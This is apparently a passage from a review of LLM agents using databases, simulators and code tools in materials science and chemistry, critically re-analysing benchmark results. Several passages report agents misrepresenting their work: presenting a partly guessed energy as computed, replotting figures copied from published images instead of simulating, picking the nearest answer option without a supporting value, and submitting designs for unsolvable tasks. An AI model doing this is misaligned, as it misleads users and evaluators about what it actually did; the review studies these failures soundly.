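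The agent followed the database less closely for superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. On average, its critical temperatures differed from the database's by 3.56 K, the database's differed from experiment by 3.38 K, and the agent's differed from experiment by 5.77 K. The first two figures add up to 6.94 K, more than 5.77 K, because they average absolute errors, while errors with opposite signs can cancel. For example, the database gives 32.7 K for magnesium diboride (MgB₂), about 6.3 K below the experimental value of about 39 K. If an agent replaced the database value with a remembered 39 K, its +6.3 K difference from the database would cancel the database's −6.3 K error, but the absolute values would still add up to 12.6 K.

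If the three averages cover the same materials, they are enough to work out whether the agent's changes helped. Suppose the changes moved its answers towards the measured values by x on average, and away from them by the remaining 3.56 − x. Then

3.38 − x + (3.56 − x) = 5.77,

which gives x ≈ 0.6 K. The other 3.0 K or so took the answers further from experiment. An agent that simply copied the database would have had an average error of 3.38 K.

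Lee and colleagues attribute the changes to the model substituting values from memory. That may be true of some materials, but it fits poorly with their finding that the model came much closer to experiment without tools, since accurate memories would have reduced the error. The model may have changed some values in another way, such as by confusing two compounds or two database entries.

### Where tools helped and where they hurt

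Lee and colleagues also compared answers with and without the tools. With tools, the mean absolute error against experiment fell from 7.88 to 5.73 GPa for bulk modulus and from 2.88 to 1.54 for the dielectric constant. But the error rose by 40% for band gaps, by 63% for the theoretical limit on a solar cell's efficiency, and more than fivefold for superconducting critical temperatures. The sample sizes differ from those in the decomposition, so the two sets of figures can't be combined.

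Tools help when the calculation is more accurate than the model's memory. According to Lee and colleagues, the model can recall little about specific dielectric constants, so even an imperfect calculation is better than its guess. By contrast, the band gaps of well-known semiconductors appear in many papers and textbooks, often as measured values, while DFT tends to underestimate them. The solar efficiency limit is calculated partly from the band gap, so an error in the gap also affects the limit.

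The band gap error depends heavily on the functional. It averaged 1.42 eV for OptB88vdW, the standard functional in JARVIS-DFT, 0.48 eV for TBmBJ and 0.27 eV for HSE06. Each average covers a different number of materials, because the database has fewer gaps from functionals that take more computation, and the HSE06 set may have been easier. The drop in error from OptB88vdW to TBmBJ is probably too large for the difference in samples to explain fully. AGAPI's agent already gives TBmBJ priority, which is the simplest improvement.

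The remaining errors are concentrated in oxides and halides (compounds of fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine). Oxides were off by 1.04 eV on average and halides by 1.05 eV, compared with 0.33 eV for chalcogenides such as sulphides and selenides. Oxides and halides make up 15 of the 53 materials in this breakdown but account for about 62% of the total error. For example, JARVIS-DFT gives the gap of corundum, the common form of aluminium oxide, as 6.43 eV with OptB88vdW and 7.57 eV with TBmBJ, while the measured gap is about 8.8 eV.

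Lee and colleagues conclude that the extra error in band gaps comes from the database, not from a failure of the agent. This is useful to developers, because fixing these gaps would take a better functional rather than a better language model. It is less useful to a user who asked about a real crystal and would have got a more accurate number without the tools. The user can still look up the tool's number, repeat the calculation and expect the true gap to be larger, but only if the agent says that the value is computed and names the functional.

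The comparison was also bound to favour memory, because it can include only measured materials, which are likely to appear in a model's training data. Of the 54 formulas in the band gap set, 50 appear in at least 1,000 publications. The test therefore covers the small group of materials for which tools are least necessary.

Lee and colleagues tried to check the role of memory by sorting the band gap errors by the number of publications on each material. The average error was 0.47 eV for the 50 most-published materials and 0.70 eV for the two least-published, which they regard as consistent with memorisation. However, the agent had its tools on and copied every gap from the database, so these errors reflect the accuracy of DFT. Two materials are also too few to show whether DFT is less accurate for obscure materials.

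### Crystals that no model has read about

For unfamiliar materials, Lee and colleagues built two sets of new structures. The first has 57 defective versions of silicon, gallium nitride, magnesium oxide, aluminium oxide and sodium chloride, in which atoms are missing, swapped or replaced by other elements. The second has 60 hypothetical compounds, made by taking a known crystal, such as zinc sulphide, and replacing one element throughout with a chemically plausible substitute. The reference band gaps came from ALIGNN, a machine-learned property predictor.

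Without tools, the model's average error was 1.86 eV on the defective crystals and 1.25 eV on the hypothetical ones. With tools, the errors fell to 0.001 and 0.003 eV. These small errors show only that the agent copied the tool's output correctly, because both the output and the reference values came from ALIGNN. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an independent reference would not change the result for the model without tools.

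That argument is doubtful because ALIGNN was also the reference for the tool-free answers. ALIGNN was trained on DFT band gaps, which for corundum are 1.2 to 2.4 eV below the measured gap, depending on the functional. A model that gave the true gap of a slightly defective crystal could therefore be scored as more than 1 eV off.

The pattern of the answers is better evidence. The model's guesses clustered around the textbook band gap of the original crystal, whatever the researchers had done to the structure. A missing atom or a new element can change the gap a great deal, so a model that keeps giving the same number is repeating the value for a different material. A calculation therefore very likely helps with such altered crystals. How much it helps depends on ALIGNN's accuracy for them, which this test can't measure.

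### When the database is also the answer key

LLaMP, an early agent for the Materials Project, raises the same problem on a larger scale. A supervisor model splits each question into parts and passes them to assistant models, each with access to one section of the database, such as elasticity or magnetism. In *LLaMP*, Chiang, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) asked several models, with and without the agent, for the bulk moduli of ten metals, the formation energies of ten compounds, and the band gaps of ten common semiconductors and ten less familiar compounds. They asked each question five times and compared the answers with the Materials Project. The table gives the average difference from the database without tools, then with them.

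| Model | Bulk modulus (GPa) | Formation energy (eV per atom) | Common band gaps (eV) | Less familiar band gaps (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.2 → 14.6 | 1.68 → 0.007 | 0.96 → 0.00 | no answers → 0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 → 15.1 | 294 → 0.00 | 0.94 → 0.30 | 0.64 → 0.30 |
| Gemini | 43.4 → 16.3 | 1.41 → 0.17 | 0.99 → 1.33 | 0.99 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 50.3 | 4.66 → 1.38 | 1.05 → 1.04 | 1.09 → 1.09 |

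With tools, GPT-4 and Claude gave values closer to the database's for every property. Llama 3, a small model that is poor at calling tools, gave values further from the database's for bulk modulus when it used them. Gemini's values for common band gaps were also further off with tools, although its two figures seem to come from different versions of the model (1.0 Pro without tools and 1.5 Flash with them). The averages exclude invalid answers, which were common in some tests. GPT-4 without tools gave a usable formation energy in only 18% of attempts, and Llama 3 with tools did so in 25%.

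Formation energies are rarely more than a few electronvolts per atom, so Claude's error of 294 eV per atom almost certainly arose because the model answered in kilojoules per mole, the usual unit in chemistry tables, and the scoring program read the numbers as electronvolts. One electronvolt per atom is 96.5 kilojoules per mole of atoms, so leaving out the conversion inflates a value nearly a hundredfold, or more if the table gives the energy per formula unit.

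The common band gaps need a different correction. With tools, GPT-4's error fell from 0.96 eV to zero, but this error was measured against calculated gaps in a database. Chiang and colleagues note in a footnote that the type of functional used to calculate these gaps underestimates measured values by 40–50%. The measured gaps of the ten semiconductors average about 2.3 eV, so a model that gave every measured value correctly would differ from the database by roughly 0.9 to 1.2 eV. Without tools, all four models differed from it by 0.94 to 1.05 eV, probably because they had recalled measured values, which the test counted as errors.

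In the first version of the paper, *LLaMP* (Chiang, Chou and Riebesell, 2024), GPT-3.5's band gaps for the same ten semiconductors differed from the database's by only 5.21%. But the later version's appendix lists LLaMP's answers as 1.12 eV for silicon and 1.42 eV for gallium arsenide. Those are textbook measurements, and standard DFT gives about half that value for silicon. The average difference between LLaMP's ten listed gaps and GPT-3.5's is exactly 5.21%. The published figure therefore seems to compare GPT-3.5's answers with values that LLaMP also gave from memory, which the researchers apparently mistook for database records.

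The first version also reports an average error of 1,104% for GPT-3.5's formation energies. Judging by the printed answers, gallium nitride alone accounts for about 60% of that average. LLaMP's value for it was −0.052 eV per atom, so close to zero that even a small difference becomes a large percentage. JARVIS-DFT lists the stable form at −0.571 eV per atom, eleven times as far from zero. The prompt's instruction to give "the smallest value" if there were several is ambiguous for negative numbers, so LLaMP may have used a less stable form. GPT-3.5's answer, −3.51 eV per atom, was far from both values.

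A similar mix-up may affect the bulk moduli. The models without tools disagreed with the database most on chromium, manganese and iron. For iron, GPT-3.5 gave 170 GPa, which matches experiment, and LLaMP gave 296 GPa, which is probably the value for another crystal form or magnetic state.

The researchers themselves picked the wrong database record for one elastic constant of sodium chloride. They criticise GPT-3.5 for answering 289 GPa and give 76 GPa as the correct value, but the 76 GPa comes from an entry with a negative shear stiffness, which means that the crystal would collapse. The other entry gives 47 GPa, close to the measured value of about 49 GPa.

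The largest LLaMP test covered magnetism in about 800 randomly chosen compounds. GPT-4's answer matched the database's type of magnetic order for 48% of them without tools and 98% with tools. But the database labels only one of the compounds antiferromagnetic, a type of order common in nature in which neighbouring atomic magnets point in opposite directions and cancel out. Chiang and colleagues explain that most Materials Project calculations start from a ferromagnetic arrangement, with the magnets aligned, and can miss an antiferromagnetic one of lower energy. GPT-4 without tools called 173 compounds antiferromagnetic, and the test counted all of those answers as wrong, though some may have been right about the real material. For iron phosphate, FePO₄, LLaMP answered "ferromagnetic" and GPT-3.5 "antiferromagnetic", and experiments on its common forms support GPT-3.5's answer.

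A correct record can also lead to a wrong answer when the agent has to build on it. Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and LLaMP to place a lithium atom in silicon's tetrahedral site, a particular gap between the silicon atoms. GPT-3.5 invented a silicon cell 66% too large in volume, while LLaMP retrieved the correct, undistorted cell from the Materials Project. Both put the lithium at the centre of the cell. This was the tetrahedral site in GPT-3.5's cell, but the Materials Project positions the silicon atoms differently, so LLaMP's lithium ended up in the wrong gap, the hexagonal site.

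### Looking up similar materials

A more demanding test withholds the answer and lets the model look up only related materials. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) reports such a test using MatMemBench, a set of 942 questions across 22 tasks. The open model Qwen3.8-27B answered first from memory and then with retrieval, in which software added solved examples from a fixed library to each question. Zhang and Tsuda also tested their own system, MatRecall, which stores its past predictions. After each prediction, the software reveals the correct answer and saves it with the question, the evidence and the size of the error, and the model can consult these records later.

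The table gives average errors for the five tasks on crystal properties. The specialised models are versions of ALIGNN, each trained on one property.

| Property | Unaided | With retrieval | MatRecall | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy (eV per atom) | 0.527 | 0.231 | 0.196 | 0.026 |
| Band gap, OptB88vdW (eV) | 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Band gap, TBmBJ (eV) | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
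| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 42.0 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 15.8 |
| Magnetic moment (Bohr magnetons) | 1.77 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Retrieval reduced the error on all five properties, and the model could not have simply copied the answers. This is better evidence than LLaMP's that grounding improves a model's estimates. However, the reference values come from JARVIS-DFT, so the errors measure distance from calculated values, which inherit the biases of DFT. Part of the improvement may come from the model learning that the questions concern computed band gaps rather than measured ones.

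An error of 0.196 eV per atom in formation energy is too large for judging stability, because synthesis becomes doubtful once the energy above hull exceeds 0.2 eV per atom. The specialised model's error is more than seven times smaller. For these properties, an agent would do better to call such a model than to estimate a value from similar materials, as Zhang and Tsuda also recommend.

The stored predictions added less than the headline results suggest. Across the 22 tasks, MatRecall improved median performance by 62% over the unaided model but by only 14.5% over simple retrieval. A version that had no stored predictions but could choose its own searches matched MatRecall on formation energy, at 0.194 eV per atom. Storing only each question and its correct answer worked almost as well as storing the full record, with a median difference of 0.4%. The store helped most when it already held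 a case from the same group of materials or processes. The median gain over the version that chose its own searches was then about 20%, compared with about 4% otherwise.

Retrieval made no real difference on one of the 22 tasks, predicting whether a vanadium compound would crystallise. The score was 0.498 with retrieval and 0.514 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a second round with new questions, retrieval made two other predictions worse. The average error in the predicted temperature for heating a mixture rose from 145 to 191 °C, and the share of correctly predicted reaction products fell from 41% to 31%. All three tasks concern laboratory work, where a small change in procedure can alter the result, so a similar recipe may not help much with the prediction. But the evidence is thin, because the fall in correctly predicted products amounts to three questions out of 32, and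 retrieval had improved both of these predictions in the first round.

Past cases from another task could do much more damage. When Zhang and Tsuda asked for formation energies but supplied only past cases about bulk modulus, which they had chosen as the related property, the average error rose from 0.59 to 22 eV per atom, probably because the model answered with numbers typical of bulk moduli in gigapascals. With past cases about band gaps, the unrelated control, the error was 0.48 eV per atom. Band gaps and formation energies are both usually a few electronvolts, so the scale of the borrowed numbers may have mattered more than how closely the properties are related. When the model had both the bulk modulus cases and the library of solved formation energies, the error was only 0.14 eV per atom. An agent that retrieves the wrong field of a database record could make the same mistake, even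 though its answer would have a source.

### Letting the agent decide when to trust a tool

Since tools sometimes make answers worse, Lee and colleagues propose that an agent should decide case by case whether to use one. It would consider whether the database covers the material and property, how far the database's values typically are from experiment for that property and functional, and how confident the model is in its own answer. The agent would skip the tool if coverage is low, the typical error is large or the model is confident. They expect this to work better than always using tools or never using them, but have not yet reported results.

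The typical error of the database is the soundest of these criteria, because researchers can measure it. It would need to be specific to a class of material, since one average for all band gaps hides the threefold difference between oxides and chalcogenides. It also has to be compared with the error in the values the model recalls from memory for the same class. An inaccurate calculated value is still worth using if the recalled value is less accurate, as it was for dielectric constants.

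The rule for low coverage is backwards, because a material that is missing from the database is often missing from the model's training text as well. In Lee and colleagues' own results, the model did badly on the defective and hypothetical crystals and, without tools, fabricated answers to 27% of their prompts about materials that don't exist. If the database has no record, the agent should run a calculation or say that it doesn't know.

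A model's confidence is also a weak guide to its accuracy. Lee and colleagues would measure confidence by asking the model the same question several times with little randomness and checking whether the answers agree. But models can be consistently wrong. In the LLaMP tests, Darwin, a model fine-tuned on scientific text, gave the same band gaps for the ten less familiar compounds in all five attempts. These differed from the database values by 1.95 eV on average, the largest error of any method in that test.

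MatMemBench offers some indirect evidence on how well models choose. When the model could decide what to look up, it beat automatic retrieval on 15 of the 22 tasks and did worse on seven. That split could easily be chance. The model was also choosing between searches, which is easier than judging whether its own memory is more accurate than a calculation.

If an agent bypasses the tool and answers from memory, its answer has no provenance, even when the remembered value is more accurate. The agent could instead report the computed band gap, name the functional used, and then search the literature for a measured gap. For anatase, it would give 2.06 eV as the Materials Project's calculation and about 3.2 eV as the experimental value, with a source for each.

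## Experiments on chemistry questions and simulator tasks

Tools made some of AGAPI's answers less accurate because the database itself was inaccurate. Tools can also reduce accuracy when a question requires reasoning as well as a value. The agent then has to choose a calculation, set it up, read the output and draw a conclusion, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps even if every number it uses is correct.

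### Chemistry tasks and exam questions

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) expanded ChemCrow, the 2023 chemistry agent, to 29 tools, including database searches, property predictors and a Python interpreter. They compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the tools on specialised tasks and exam questions. The specialised tasks involved molecules and reactions, with 50 examples per task. The exam questions came from MMLU (high school and college), SciBench (college calculations) and GPQA (graduate level).

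| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with tools | Claude | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure to systematic name | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| Systematic name to structure | 0% | 64% | 10% | 68% |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Finding starting materials | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| MMLU chemistry (70 questions) | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| SciBench chemistry (223) | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
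| GPQA chemistry (93) | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

On the specialised tasks, the agent mainly had to pick the right tool and pass on its output, so it was about as accurate as the tool. GPT-4o scored 78% on reaction products, the same as a specialised neural network used without a language model.

On the exam questions, five of the six scores fell. The exception was Claude's score on SciBench, where it often used Python for the arithmetic. GPT-4o's drop on GPQA amounts to about six questions, which could be chance, but the overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance.

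A chemist and two doctoral students classified the errors that GPT-4o made when using tools. On the specialised tasks, all but one of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly from wrong predictions by neural networks. On MMLU, more than 90% of the 64 errors were mistakes in reasoning.

In one case, the agent had to work out what remains after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. Python correctly gave 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine molecules. Each bromine molecule reacts with two rubidium atoms, so the rubidium uses up only 0.00585 moles of bromine and some bromine is left over. The agent wrote down all these numbers but still concluded that the bromine would run out first. A provenance check would have flagged none of the numbers.

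Yu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Having to plan, choose tools and interpret outputs may distract the model from the problem, and tool outputs that are wrong or conflict with its own knowledge may confuse it. The error analysis only weakly supports either explanation, because the researchers did not classify the errors models made without tools. Those errors were probably mostly reasoning mistakes too.

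But this loss can be avoided. When the prompt included five worked examples of tool use, Claude's MMLU score with tools rose to 82.9%, above the 78.6% it reached with five examples and no tools. Training may also help. In *CheMatAgent*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose among 137 tools and fill in their inputs, and they report better results on chemistry questions.

ChemToolAgent also shows how a "tool" result can be the model's own parametric knowledge. One of the agent's 29 tools, AiExpert, put questions to the same language model. In one run, the agent sent a badly formatted structure to a side-effect predictor and got an error. It then asked AiExpert, which speculated about liver damage, and the agent wrongly answered that the compound had known side effects on the liver. A log would show a tool call behind that answer, even though AiExpert had no information the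 model lacked.

### Questions that need a simulator

PHREEQC is a program that simulates the chemistry of natural waters, such as how minerals dissolve in groundwater. The same input always gives the same output. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 four-option questions about 21 simulation setups. The agent has to write an input file, run the program and find the requested value. The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so a good estimate is not enough to identify the right answer.

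Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 42.0% to 83.5% with the simulator. Longer written reasoning without the simulator changed the scores of the five models in the table below by at most eight points, and lowered two of them.

The net gain combines improvements on some questions with losses on others. Without the simulator, Opus answered 84 of the 200 questions correctly. With it, the model kept 70 of those, lost 14, and gained 97 of the 116 it had missed, for a total of 167 correct answers (83.5%). Zhang and colleagues call the share of correct answers that a model keeps its retention, which for Opus is 70/84, or 83.3%. The last column below shows how often the agent succeeded on questions the unaided model had missed.

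| Model | Right unaided | Kept | Lost | Gained | Right with simulator | Retention | Success on missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 70 | 14 | 97 | 167 | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 64 | 10 | 104 | 168 | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 35 | 19 | 110 | 145 | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 108 | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 46 | 32 | 62 | 108 | 59.0% | 50.8% |

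The researchers conclude that using the simulator made the models fail some questions they could otherwise answer. The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation, that many of the correct unaided answers were probably lucky guesses. With four options, a guess would be right a quarter of the time. If the unaided answers reflected real knowledge, the agents should have done clearly better on those questions than on the rest, but none of the five did so by more than chance could explain. If so many were guesses, retention mostly measures how well a model operates the simulator.

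In a follow-up paper, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) re-ran all 200 questions and rejected 42 for faults such as missing units, unstable values and, in one case, a wrong answer key. On the remaining 158, Opus scored 87.3% and Sonnet 91.8% with the simulator.

An expert read all 55 of GPT-5.4's errors for the original paper. In 35 of them, the agent built the wrong simulation. For example, leaving out one keyword can make PHREEQC accept a starting pH that it should have calculated. The program then runs normally and returns a precise answer to a different problem. In another 12, the output contained the right value but the agent did not use it.

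### How the form of the output causes errors

Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score fell from 38.5% to 23.5% with the simulator. A PHREEQC report can run to more than 800,000 characters, so the software saved it to a file and gave the agent a table of contents with line numbers. Gemini typically opened files nine times per question and had only 24 steps to finish. It ran out of steps on 117 questions and gave 32 answers that the grading program could not read, but only three of its readable answers were wrong.

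When the software instead put up to 100,000 characters of the report into the model's context, Gemini typically opened files twice. It ran out of steps on 57 questions, and its score doubled to 47.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed (94% before and 92% after), so the new format mainly helped it finish more questions.

More tool calls are not a sign of better grounding. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tested how well agents estimate the cost of the chemicals for a reaction. Models that hardly used tools scored near zero. But for most of the leading models, failed runs contained more tool calls than successful ones, often because the agent kept requesting supplier quotes without choosing a product.

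The table of contents also lowered GPT-5.1's score by 9.5 points and GPT-5.2's by 7.5. The original paper attributed this to the models' limited ability to navigate long reports. For the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues re-ran 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls and checked whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it and answered with it. They found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had not opened the report in 42% to 60% of runs. These models usually answered from a second file they had told PHREEQC to write, which gave the same results with more digits.

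In one example, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750, one of the wrong options. In the 35 cases where cutting off digits would lead to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 made this mistake 26 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it once.

To separate the effect of the format from the quality of the simulation, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one in both formats. The model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the report in view and 61.8% with the table of contents. This is strong evidence that the format alone caused errors.

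An instruction to round correctly did not help, but an instruction to answer only from the report eliminated the cut-off digits and raised GPT-5.4's score from 73.4% to 81.6%. The equivalent for a materials agent would be to tell it which file holds the final relaxed energy when a calculation writes several output files.

An agent that answers 2.750 when the file gives 2.75065 misreports the value, but few chemists would care about the difference. It counts as an error here because the answer options differ by so little. The same habit had worse effects when the agent's own file contained a different quantity, such as the logarithm of an activity (an effective concentration), and the agent used it to answer.

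### Writing code for materials software

Many materials agents write code that calls a library instead of using ready-made tools. *MatTools* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pymatgen, the library that Crystalyse uses for hull comparisons. The first part has 69,225 multiple-choice questions about the library's code and documentation, and the best general-purpose models answered more than 80% correctly. The second part has 49 coding problems that require 138 results, mostly about defects in crystals, such as the energy of an extra atom squeezed into gallium nitride. A program runs the model's code and compares the results with the expected values.

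GPT-4o wrote code that ran for fewer than half of the problems, and it produced under a fifth of the correct results. Its scores rose when software retrieved relevant documentation for it, and rose again when it could also see its code's output and revise the code. The last two columns show the counts for two kinds of error in a sample that the researchers sorted by hand.

| GPT-4o setup | Code runs | Correct results | Invented functions | Logic errors |
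|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 45.6% | 18.4% | 7 | 5 |
| With documentation | 67.3% | 39.6% | 2 | 8 |
| With documentation and revision | 85% | 55% | 1 | 12 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the best documentation from the library's code. It described every function and gave more usage examples than the official version, with which only about 24% of results were correct.

Calls to functions that do not exist in the library are clear fabrications, and looking things up reduced them, as the theory predicts. They are fairly harmless because the program stops with an error. A logic error is more dangerous because the code runs and returns a wrong value that looks like any other result. Logic errors may have risen partly because code that would previously have crashed now runs far enough to reach them. The counts are small, but they suggest that better grounding changes the kinds of errors that remain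 as well as their number.

These results cover models up to early 2025. *CompMat-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to GPT-6.2 Astra and two Gemini 4 models. Its 94 tasks draw on 15 published studies and 12 simulation codes, including the DFT programs VASP and Quantum ESPRESSO. A run passes only if the submitted result meets every check, a stricter standard than producing code that runs.

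### Newer models with and without tools

The broadest recent comparison is by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*. They tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, including designing molecules, planning syntheses, computing energies and identifying compounds from measurements. They gave the agents 75 specialised tools and scored each task from 0 to 1.

Every model did much better with tools. GLM-5.3 had the highest average with tools, 0.545, compared with 0.239 without them. The other models' scores rose by factors of 2.0 to 3.1. A few tasks are unfair to a model without tools. In one group, for example, an agent gets credit only for reaction conditions it has tested. But the two most obvious groups of this kind account for at most about 0.03 of GLM-5.3's 0.31 gain.

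Tools did not help with predicting reaction yields, where even the best model did no better than a program that always gives the same number. Only one of 140 predictions for reactions with measured yields below 20% came within 10 percentage points of the measured value. GLM-5.3 predicted 80% for a reaction that yielded 0.5%. It had considered that an additive might disable the catalyst but dismissed the idea as speculative.

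These tasks resemble ChemToolAgent's specialised tasks more than its exam questions. The results confirm that tools still help newer models with such tasks, but they do not show whether tools still lower those models' accuracy on exam questions.

### Wrong answers, guesses and inventions

As in the tests without tools, a low score is not evidence of fabrication. Giving Gemini 3 Flash Preview the simulator with its table of contents lowered its accuracy, but also cut its wrong answers from 123 to three. The model was less useful with the simulator because it usually gave no readable answer.

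Correct answers can also lack support. In the PHREEQC follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent had never obtained the right value for 5% to 31% of its correct numerical answers, depending on the model and setup. Most often, its simulated value matched none of the answer options, and it picked the nearest one despite instructions to fix the simulation. Without options, the agent would have had to report its own wrong value, invent one or admit failure.

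By contrast, a person who had used PHREEQC for eight years answered 60 of a set of 75 sound questions correctly, got two wrong, and abstained on 13 because the simulation matched no option. Ordinary scoring gives this user 80%, less than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gives no credit for abstaining.

Seven of the design tasks in *Crucible* have no solution, and the correct response is to submit an explicit null. Agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after writing that a constraint could not be satisfied. Seven tasks are too few for a precise rate, but the result fits the prediction that models keep guessing when their tools cannot supply an answer.

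An agent can also submit a number that is partly calculated and partly guessed. In another *Crucible* task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find the energy difference between two shapes of a molecule. The software rejected four of its eight planned calculations because they would have exceeded the computing budget. The agent recognised that the remaining results were not enough for its method, so it filled the gap by scaling a correction from the other shape. It submitted the result as the computed energy, 4.50 kilocalories per mole, which was twice the reference value. A chemist might make the same estimate but would label it as one. The grader recorded only that the value was outside the permitted range, as it would have for an honest but inaccurate calculation.

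## Studies of agent runs and where the tool loop fails

Researchers can rarely tell from a wrong final answer which step of a run caused it. The agent may have queried the wrong record, skipped a calculation, misreported the output or ignored a result that contradicted its conclusion. Several teams have therefore examined the individual steps, often in fields other than materials science.

### Queries with invented identifiers

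An agent can invent the input to a tool as well as the answer. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, tested this on six simulated businesses, including an aircraft parts factory, a drug manufacturer and a warehouse. The model Qwen3-32B had to answer 72 questions, such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?", by calling an analysis tool with the right identifier, but the questions used only everyday names.

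When the tools accepted any text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%). While developing the system, Chethan had seen an agent look up the bonding station under an invented identifier, "BOND-1", when the database called it S4. The search found nothing, and the agent reported that the station had no recorded failures, although it had the highest failure rate on the line that week. A provenance check would not have caught this error, because the empty result came from a real tool call.

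Chethan's remedy uses an ontology, a structured description of each business's stations, products and failure codes and how they relate. The software gives the model only identifiers from the ontology. If the model sends anything else, the software blocks the query and returns the valid options so the model can try again. If the identifier is valid, the software adds context, such as the failure codes for that station, and labels the result with the ontology version. Under these rules, the model invented no identifiers and all 72 queries returned correct results.

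The software rejects invented identifiers, so their absence was certain in advance. The 72 correct results are more informative because the model could still have picked the wrong station, although five of the six businesses had only six stations. Without the rules, only 14 queries returned correct results. The paper is inconsistent about the rest. Its text counts 27 empty results among the 31 invented identifiers, but its table lists those 27 separately, as valid queries that found nothing.

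Chethan, who works for Siemens, acknowledges that a plain list of allowed values would probably have prevented most of the errors without the rest of the ontology. The experiment tested neither this nor the even simpler step of putting valid identifiers in the prompt. It also covered only one model and used simulated data.

In a materials database, the same mistake could make an unstable compound look stable. To compare a new K–Y–Zr–O compound with the hull, an agent has to retrieve the competing phases. If it writes the elements in a form the database doesn't recognise, the search may return an empty list. An agent that takes this to mean there are no competing phases will wrongly conclude that nothing is more stable. The tool can prevent this by replying differently to an invalid query than to a valid query with no matches.

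The Materials Project has too many entries for a tool to list every allowed identifier. An agent can instead search by formula and fetch only entries that the search returned. Checking that an identifier exists would not be enough, because an invented identifier may belong to a real entry for another material.

### Figures without simulations

Even with valid inputs, an agent may not run the calculation that the user asked for. FermiLink is a harness (software around a coding model) that supplies documentation for simulation packages and monitors long jobs. In *FermiLink*, Meng, Bocanegra Vargas and colleagues (2026) used it with GPT-5.3-Codex to reproduce 132 published figures, three for each of 44 packages. Another AI agent chose the papers without first assessing their difficulty. The researchers prompted FermiLink to use the named package with the same parameters as the paper.

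The agent ran new simulations for 74 figures (56%). For another 44 (33%), it plotted existing data instead, and it failed to produce the remaining 14. Human evaluators judged that 30 of the 74 simulated figures agreed closely with the originals, 35 agreed qualitatively and nine differed substantially.

Some of the replotted figures used data that the original researchers had released. For others, the agent extracted the data from the pixels of the published image, which Meng and colleagues call "functionally copying". A test that compared only the figures would rate such a copy above many real simulations. The agent tended to replot when it lacked the inputs for a simulation, which resembles guessing after a null result.

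Meng and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to check the process as well as the output. For a materials agent, that would mean finding a completed DFT run in the log before accepting a band gap that the agent reports as computed.

A completed run can still solve a slightly different problem from the one intended. In one test, FermiLink was used to reproduce a figure from a paper with QuTiP, a package for simulating quantum systems. The paper's definition of one function differed from the QuTiP documentation's by a factor of two. FermiLink follows the documentation by design, so reproducing the figure depended on someone noticing the difference.

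### Running the same task again

An agent may also complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Lee and colleagues ran four tasks ten times each at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Task for the AGAPI agent | Successes at temperature 0 | Successes at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Build an interface between gallium nitride and aluminium nitride | 10 | 9 |
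| Compute an X-ray diffraction pattern for silicon | 8 | 9 |
| Remove an atom from silicon and predict the band gap | 7 | 9 |
| Look up properties of molybdenum diselenide | 10 | 5 |
| All tasks | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The overall difference is only three runs and could easily be chance. The fall from ten to five on the lookup, the simplest task, is less likely to be. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but this was one of four, which raises the odds that at least one would show such a difference by chance.

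The agent removed an atom successfully in only seven of ten runs at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should choose the most likely word every time. In some failed runs, it stopped to ask the user for clarification. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence of reliability, even at temperature 0.

A run counted as a success if the answer named the requested material and contained the expected kind of result, such as a band gap in electronvolts. An invented band gap could pass this test, so the success rates measure how often the agent finishes a task. The share of correct answers may be lower.

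### Errors in the final answer

After a tool returns the right value, the model still has to report it correctly. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to test whether software can detect errors at this stage. It contains 48,741 exchanges involving general-purpose tools, such as those for stock recommendations and colour conversion. The researchers created many of the errors by editing correct exchanges, for example by changing a value in the tool's output so that the answer contradicted it.

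They also collected natural errors by having four small open models write 9,163 answers from real tool outputs. Other language models judged the answers and found errors in 2,155 of them, or about 24%. The true rate could be higher, because the final judge reviewed only 15% of the cases where the first two disagreed.

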